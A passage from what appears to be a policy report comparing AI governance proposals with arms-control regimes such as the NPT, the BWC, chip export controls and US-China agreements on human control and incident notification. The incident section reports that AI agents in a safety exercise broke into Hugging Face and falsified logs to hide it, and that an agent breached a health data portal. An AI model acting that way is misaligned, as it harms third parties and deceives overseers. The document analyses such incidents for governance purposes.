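Testing may be a much greater burden than in the example, though. If it delays a country's best model while a rival's companies continue, the government may see testing as a limit on its own economic and military power. The temptation to break the agreement then resembles the temptation to break an arms treaty. Cooperation is also less valuable if some countries stay out. For example, if ten countries have companies that can publish comparable models and only nine test carefully, an attacker can download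 a model from the tenth.

Rivals may not agree on whom to stop, because governments sometimes ally with groups that their rivals consider terrorists. An AI model that helps well-resourced attackers could also help a state's own weapons scientists. A government with a secret weapons programme would join a campaign against terrorists but resist any measure that let outsiders see how its laboratories use AI.

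The BWC's history shows how disputes about trade can obscure a shared interest. Article X requires parties to cooperate in the peaceful use of biology, which is the main benefit the treaty offers poorer countries. *BWC Article X* (2025) finds that each party decides for itself what the article requires, because no protocol or institution supports it. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, while exporters insist on deciding alone what might contribute to a weapon. They have argued about this for decades, and it was probably the most difficult subject at the August 2026 session.

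Restrictions on biological AI models would extend the same argument to software. A country that was denied a model for vaccine research could cite Article X, and the exporter could reply that Article III forbids helping another state acquire biological weapons.

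## Nuclear non-proliferation: restraint in exchange for access

The promise to share technology is central to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whereas in the biological weapons treaty it is a source of side disputes. Under the NPT, most of the world's states agreed not to build nuclear weapons. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology, and the five states that kept their weapons promised to work towards disarmament. Some proposals for AI offer a similar bargain, with access to chips and models instead of reactors.

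### The bargain and the pressure behind it

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet this definition. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

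Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. Article III requires them to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

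The promise of disarmament is the loosest part of the bargain. NTI's *Understanding the text of the treaty* describes the preamble's aim of disarmament as vague, with no clear timeline. The world's warhead stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. It would be hard to prove that either government had negotiated in bad faith.

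States also had reasons to join the NPT that are not in its text. The United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and South Korea, which reduced their need for a bomb. It could also threaten to withdraw its help. South Korea was running a secret weapons programme when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and it planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would put at risk its civil nuclear cooperation and wider relationship with South Korea, which gave up the purchase in 1976.

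Suppliers also applied pressure. The treaty forbids parties to sell nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless the material is under inspection. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate stricter rules. A government that wanted a bomb now risked losing its fuel supply, losing its allies, and facing economic sanctions.

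The bargain gives countries civil nuclear technology, and with it some of the skills they would need to build a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that two other effects offset this one. A civil programme attracts attention that makes secret weapons work easier to detect, and it makes sanctions more damaging, because the country's power stations depend on foreign supplies.

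### How close to a bomb a party may come

The treaty never defines "manufacture". Assembling a bomb plainly counts, but it is less clear whether enriching uranium or testing detonators does. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that building a prototype would count. Other activities could also be violations if their purpose was to acquire a bomb. Enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would not be a violation.

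Inspectors mostly track the amount of nuclear material, which is easier to measure. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors plan their visits so that they would notice in time if a significant quantity went missing. A state can legally own many significant quantities as long as it declares them and uses them peacefully.

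Iran shows how far apart the two standards can be. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, while its only nuclear power station runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the IAEA's estimate that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, and its director's caution that this does not mean Iran has one.

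The NPT sets no maximum enrichment level, so an accuser would have to prove what the uranium was for. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that Iran has since raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, the level used in weapons. Even that would not prove the uranium was meant for a weapon, because some navies run submarines on such fuel.

A state can also violate Article II without a significant quantity of nuclear material. Engineers can design a bomb and test its conventional explosives without any enriched uranium. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to a bomb until 2003, and some work after that, but had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to this work. Lawyers could argue about whether such studies already counted as "manufacture".

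The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers closed much of this gap by setting numerical limits. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. When it exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019, inspectors confirmed this almost immediately, without anyone having to prove intent. By then the United States had left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions, so Iran was no longer getting much of what it had been promised.

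### Whether the treaty changed behaviour

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Iraq, a party throughout the 1980s, tried to do so and hid its weapons programme from inspectors, who at the time checked only the material it declared. The IAEA exposed the programme after the 1991 Gulf War and later offered states a voluntary protocol with wider inspection rights.

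The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the NPT caused the other states' restraint. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews thirteen statistical studies. Six associated the NPT with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Downs and colleagues raise the same difficulty about treaties in general. A government with no interest in the bomb joins gladly, while one that wants it may join under pressure from allies, as South Korea did. Both appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons.

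The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They used measurable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had similar estimates. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

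Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, and governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that uninterested states have a 1 percent chance of pursuing a bomb in a given year while secretly interested ones have a 10 percent chance. The two estimates would be the same if about 2 percent of the members and 63 percent of the matched non-members were secretly interested. The hidden difference between countries that look alike on measured traits would have to be very large, which supports CSIS's view that only a large bias could reverse the finding. A smaller bias could still mean that the treaty's real effect was much less than sixfold.

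Contrary to the objection, Kaplow (2015) argues that international institutions such as treaties can affect outcomes even if they only reveal what governments already want. Argentina and Brazil both ran suspicious nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, then accepted mutual inspections and joined the NPT in the 1990s. Their leaders had probably turned away from the bomb before they joined, but each country still gained evidence that the other had done the same. Such evidence can prevent an arms race in an assurance game, where each state prefers not to arm as long as it expects the other not to.

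### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the decision a day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new power reactors, which were never finished.

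That agreement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT the next day, claiming it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The treaty lets a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It does not require a departing state to return equipment or material.

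North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006 and had tested six by September 2017. Outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea left it lawfully. The fact sheet *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) excludes North Korea from its count of 188 parties.

Inspectors had caught North Korea's false declaration more than a decade before its first nuclear test, so detection was not the main problem. But the Security Council imposed no sanctions for the nuclear programme until the test. China feared a collapse on its border, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Harsh sanctions followed, but by then North Korea had a weapon that made stronger measures too dangerous. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

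### Iran stays in and is attacked

Iran has remained a party. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its inspection duties. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. UN sanctions returned that September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause in the 2015 arrangements. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

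The attacks destroyed much of the nuclear programme but also reduced what inspectors knew about it. According to the Los Angeles Times, by November 2026 the IAEA had still not seen the sites hit in June 2025 and could not verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 percent. It did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had been due to visit on the day the first attack began. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss resuming monitoring under the threat of more strikes, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to inspections once conditions allowed.

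The two cases set a bad precedent for governments deciding whether to comply. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and suffered sanctions, while Iran stayed in, stopped short of a bomb and suffered both sanctions and two military campaigns. Iran's long conflict with Israel makes it a special case, because most parties have no comparable enemy. But a bargain works only if a state that holds back expects to be safer than one that cheats successfully, and Iran's experience makes that harder to believe.

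### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The title refers to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered to share civil nuclear technology. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposes that the United States and its allies found a group whose members make three commitments:

- to regulate the most advanced AI systems on their own territory, so that these meet common standards against catastrophic risks
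- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members
- to stop non-members from undermining the agreement, for example through export controls on chips and on large amounts of cloud computing.

Benefits could include subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training or cash. National governments would enforce the standards, and experts from a central organisation and other members would check their work. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related rule under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation.

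Benefits deter cheating only if the other members can take them away. In the hopeless case from the first section, $T=25$ and the required chance of detection was 1.22. Suppose membership also brings access worth 2 in every period until the others expel the cheater. $R$ rises from 3 to 5 and $T$ to 27, while $P$ stays at 1, and the required chance falls to about 0.61. But if the cheater can keep the benefit after expulsion, $P$ rises to 3 and the required chance goes back to 1.22, so the members provide the benefit without gaining any deterrence.

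O'Keefe warns that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Members could prevent this by instead giving access to models that run in the supplier's data centres, since the supplier could cut off that access. But the recipient would then depend on the supplier, which could also withdraw access over an unrelated quarrel.

### Who controls the supply

The proposal relies on the semiconductor industry being unusually concentrated. When O'Keefe wrote, the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. Nvidia, an American company, designed the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made 90 percent of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024)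 argues that this concentration makes computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and governments can count chips and deny them to particular buyers.

The United States has used this leverage against China since 2022, but has not offered chips in return for limits on AI. The January 2025 US rule on model weights, since withdrawn, also covered chips and divided countries into three groups. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia remained barred, and most others faced restrictions between these extremes.

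In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions in January. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply and that the recipient had adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and the government took a 25 percent charge. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

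On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened the policy again with an interim rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. finanzen.at's *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips* (2026) reports that the rule required licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and that China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion". The next day Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping even the permitted chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

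Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China could therefore get better chips by waiting or making a trade deal, but Washington had not publicly offered chips in return for safer AI.

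Smugglers also evade the controls by buying chips for other countries and sending them on to China. In one American case, they allegedly used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. This evidence is indirect, but it fits earlier claims by American officials.

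### Why buyers may build their own

A buyer that has seen the rules change this often has good reason to look for another source. If it expects a 20 percent chance of a cut-off each year, it can expect only about five years of supply on average. Cutting off buyers for reasons unrelated to compliance also weakens the incentive to comply, because buyers that follow the rules then lose the same benefit that violators are threatened with losing.

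Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the American bans led Chinese companies to work harder on their own chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910C. American officials apparently allowed the H200 sales partly to slow this work. Beijing considered making companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones. China also has leverage. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November 2026, and that China could reimpose controls on rare earths.

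Buyers might also distrust the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a rival who designed chips with built-in monitoring could include hidden flaws or restrict the chips remotely. Very suspicious states might accept only a new design they had helped create.

O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and didn't join. He leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. The stricter alternative, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a strategy of control, would keep advanced AI within a small group of American allies, giving countries outside the group even more reason to find another supplier.

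### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Highly enriched uranium is hard to make and has few uses besides weapons, some research reactors and naval propulsion, so most countries lose little by giving it up. Advanced chips can run a hospital's software but can also help design a pathogen, so a country denied them loses far more. O'Keefe calls this difference the most obvious flaw in the analogy. The chips' broad usefulness makes access a stronger incentive, but it also makes the limits harder to accept and gives excluded states more reason to build their own chip factories.

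AI also has no settled equivalent of a significant quantity. Physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Compute thresholds, legal limits on the computation used to train a model, would therefore need regular revision.

The most serious difference is that people can copy software. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium, an inspector can measure the shortfall, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a state that refused the bargain could make do with an open-weight model from outside the group.

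Chips may give suppliers more leverage than uranium does in one respect. Enriched uranium stays usable practically indefinitely, while chips wear out and fall behind newer ones within years. An expelled state would still have its existing models, but it would find it harder to keep up.

### The complaint about unequal treaties

India has long refused to join the NPT, objecting that it allows nuclear weapons only to the states that tested them first. Many states that did join share this complaint. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Scheinman (2021) reports that some governments see the slow pace of disarmament as bad faith, while others blame relations between the major powers. Governments also disagree about whether faster disarmament would make other states more willing to forgo nuclear weapons.

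Defenders of the NPT reply that a non-nuclear state benefits mainly from its neighbours' restraint. Brazil is safer without an Argentine bomb whether or not France disarms. The five also had their weapons before the treaty existed, so refusing to sign would not have removed them. This explains why an unequal treaty could still be worth joining, but it gives the five little reason to keep their own promise. The non-nuclear states could press them while the treaty was still due for renewal after 25 years, but in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, but the exemption gave it much of the access that other states had received in exchange for forgoing such weapons.

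*Chips for Peace* would be formally less unequal, since the United States would also have to regulate its own companies. But a government that controls the chips can threaten to expel other members, and they have no similar threat to make in return. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the benefits from the start, and suggests procedures to restrain the most powerful members. The deal could still attract a country with no prospect of training a leading model, which would gain useful services and give up little. But China would have to accept limits on an industry it already has, in exchange for chips that Washington might withhold again.

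## The United States and China: nuclear launch and AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed on one limit to military AI without either offering chips or anything else in return. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included the promise in its own account of the meeting. They signed no treaty, so breaking the promise would not violate any legal text, and neither government gave the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

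### What the 2024 statement covers

The statement clearly rules out a computer that launches nuclear missiles by itself. It doesn't cover early warning, where governments are probably more tempted to use AI. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If software had combined the satellite data with other evidence and shown him only "98 percent probability of attack", he would have had less reason to doubt it. A leader who retaliated based on that number would have made the decision himself, consistent with the statement, but would still have started a war because of a machine's mistake.

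China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But according to the Pentagon, it is building the ability to launch while an enemy's missiles are still in the air, which would make its launch decisions depend heavily on warning data.

The statement also doesn't cover AI advice to commanders. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A president who has ten minutes to decide and approves the first option on a list is exercising little judgement.

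The 2024 statement also does not require a human to decide during the crisis. A leader could order in advance that missiles launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and all communications fail. The leader would have made that decision, but a machine would carry it out based on facts the leader never saw. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this situation, although by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. The Geneva drafts still count a weapon as autonomous if its operator only set the parameters beforehand, but the 2024 statement has no such clarification.

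### The vote at the United Nations

In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Almost 120 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

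Their opposition is compatible with wanting humans to control missile launches. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That promise is wider than the one Biden and Xi made because it also covers early warning, which informs a decision. But nuclear command also includes radios, satellites and cyber defence, where AI could make a system safer. Governments also keep the details secret. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and that the United States and China need to find red lines both can accept.

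Another vote that month suggests that the United States objected partly to the United Nations itself. Bruun and colleagues report that 167 states supported a resolution on military AI in general, which did little more than arrange three days of informal talks in Geneva. Five states opposed it, including the United States and Russia. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

### Why the promise might hold without inspectors

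A government that lets a machine launch its missiles endangers itself. Suppose a country's warning system has a 10 percent chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. A machine that always fired in response would have an 88 percent chance of starting a nuclear war within twenty years. If human officers caught 99 of every 100 such alarms, the chance would be about 2 percent.

The table uses invented payoffs to show what this means for two rivals. Each state starts with 10 and loses 4 for every machine in charge of a launch, whether its own or its rival's, because an accidental war would destroy both countries. It gains 1 for having its own machine, because its rival can then be surer of retaliation.

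| The state's choice | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival hands launch to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge | 10 | 6 |
| Hand launch to a machine | 7 | 3 |
| Keep humans in charge, but fear a disarming strike | 5 | 1 |

In the first two rows, keeping humans in charge is better whatever the rival does (10 against 7, or 6 against 3). A state would keep this promise even if it were certain that its rival was breaking it, so the promise needs no inspectors.

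The third row describes a state that fears its enemy could destroy its leaders or its missiles before anyone gave an order. This fear lowers its payoff by 5 as long as it waits for a human decision. It now does better by handing over the launch, getting 7 instead of 5 if the other state waits and 3 instead of 1 if the other state hands over too. If both states reason this way, each gets 3 when both could have had 5, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With the same weight on the future as in the first section's main example, 0.9, a detection chance of 0.11 per period would be enough to keep both states compliant. But even that chance is optimistic when the violation is a few lines of code or a sealed order in a bunker.

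In a milder case, the state fears a disarming strike only if its rival has automated. Keeping humans in charge then gives it a payoff of 10 if its rival does the same and 1 if its rival automates. It should keep humans in charge if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to do so. This is an assurance game, and here the 2024 statement could make a difference by raising each side's estimate of how likely the other is to keep humans in charge.

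The promise therefore depends mostly on whether each country believes that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. The United States is unlikely to fear losing too many, because it has submarines at sea. China has more reason to worry. It refuses to join three-way talks on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, the fear of losing too many weapons would grow, and so would the temptation to automate launches.

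### The dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks produced no concrete decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus (2024). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) conclude that future delegations should include both senior officials and technical experts. They want a modest exchange of technical practices instead of arms control-style negotiations.

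The talks restarted under President Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that there would be a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not initially say whether it accepted.

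It apparently did within days. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council calls it AI.

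According to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a broader version from the same interview, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This version covers much more, since a loitering munition's choice of one truck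 as a target is a military decision but not a major operation. "Involved" is also a weaker requirement than "control", because the officer who switches a system on is involved in whatever it does afterwards.

VOA points out that no written statement contains the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but does not mention military operations. The two presidents also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which repeats that nuclear war "must never be fought" and promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi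 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

The dialogue's exchange was due in November, but neither government had published a result by early December. The presidents expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments could also easily mean different things by "human control". After the May summit, both advertised a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by the term.

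### What would trigger a notice

The September announcements do not define an incident. The American proposal had covered incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That leaves each government to decide what threatens it.

Experts interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested several tests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wants both leaders to be told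 quickly about anything that involves nuclear command.

Two incidents from 2026 show why the choice of test matters. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's test would require a notice to China about the Hugging Face breach, although the victim was American. Chan's test might not, since nobody lost power or medical care. The Australian case might fall outside both tests because the victim was in neither country, and a channel between two governments does not help the other states that agents can reach.

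A treaty would also have to specify when the deadline for giving notice starts. OpenAI dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July and says it discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a treaty had required notice within 24 hours of the break-in, the American government would have missed the deadline without knowing that it applied. The deadline would have to run from when the company or the government learned of the incident, but a government could then delay its duty to report by not asking about incidents.

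Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for passing the reports on. They would probably also need technical staff for the channel. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* estimates that such arrangements will take at least one to two years, because each side needs institutions that can define risk thresholds and speak with authority.

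### Responsibility for a break-in nobody ordered

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, although nobody told it to. The break-in is an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, but the company may still be at fault, for example because it gave the agent attack tools and an open internet connection.

Whether the break-in is also an act of the United States depends on rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. A company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, if it exercises governmental powers that the law gave it, or if the government later adopts the conduct as its own. None of these conditions seems to fit the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI was running its own exercise.

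The rule for a state's own organs is much stricter. A state is responsible for what its army does, even when soldiers exceed their orders. If the agent belonged to a military cyber unit and moved from a training network into the hospital's, the government would almost certainly still be responsible, even if it proved that nobody had ordered this. The rules don't mention software, but it is natural to treat an agent as a tool of the unit that runs it.

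Even when a company alone is responsible for a break-in, its government may have failed in its duty of due diligence. After the 2026 cases, the American government can hardly claim that it did not know of the risk. Its main response has been a voluntary accord with six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and announce how they would stop models accessing systems "in unexpected ways", both by 31 December 2026. These measures are some evidence of care, but they would be weak evidence if a company ignored them and the government did nothing.

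In the first hours, officials in Beijing would more urgently need to know whether the attack was deliberate. An accidental intrusion and an intentional one can look the same from inside the hospital's network, especially if the agent has altered the logs. Tsinghua CISS warns that the two powers distrust each other so deeply that they could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, so American officials might also assume that an attack was deliberate.

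### Two older agreements about accidents

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident settles several points that the AI channel leaves open. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must then notify the states that may be affected "forthwith" and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The duty covers companies under a state's jurisdiction as well as its own plants. Governments may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

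The convention has no penalties, but radiation crosses borders and other countries can measure it, so a government that stays silent risks embarrassment. That risk does not always lead governments to report. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any plant there had released it, and no government gave notice. An AI agent's intrusion may be easier to hide, because the victim can discover the damage without learning whose agent caused it.

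The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with conduct that could be mistaken for an attack. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. The two governments agreed, among other things, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and their naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement put no limit on ships or weapons. Dangerous encounters seem to have become rarer, and the contacts continued through most of the tension of the 1980s. Captains had reason to comply, because breaking the rules put their own crews at risk and the other navy could respond in kind the same day.

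A similar rule for AI might forbid testing agents equipped with attack tools on any network connected to the internet. It might also have engineers from both countries review the year's failures together. The tests would be less realistic, but also less likely to result in attacks on the companies' own customers.

The United States and China have had a weaker naval arrangement, mainly for consultation, since 1998. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that delegations met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. The meetings stopped in August 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024. During that gap, in February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel that either side can suspend in protest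 might likewise be closed during the kind of crisis it was built for.

### Whether the channel is worth having

Sceptics can point out that the channel has no definition of an incident and creates no duty to report one. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. This was still unclear two months later. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides have agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, which is less than the September announcements suggested.

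Each government also has reasons to conceal an incident. By reporting one, it admits fault, may reveal what a secret model can do, and gives its rival an argument for new restrictions. Trump told reporters after Shenzhen that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believes this will not want to report its failures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

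The reply is that a warning can protect the state that sends it. Let $c$ be the cost of giving notice, $p$ the chance that the other side discovers an unreported incident, $L$ the resulting embarrassment, $r$ the chance that it mistakes the incident for an attack and retaliates, and $W$ the damage from retaliation. If notice removes the last two risks, a government should send it when

$$c \le pL + rW.$$

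With $c=2$, $p=0.3$ and $L=3$, the expected loss from embarrassment alone is only 0.9, so the government keeps quiet. If the incident also carries a 2 percent chance of retaliation, with a loss of 100, the right-hand side rises to 2.9 and the government does better by giving notice. We should therefore expect governments to give notice of an agent loose in a power grid but not of one that copied some files. That may be good enough for preventing war, but it is a serious loss for learning how agents escape their operators, because the small incidents are probably more common.

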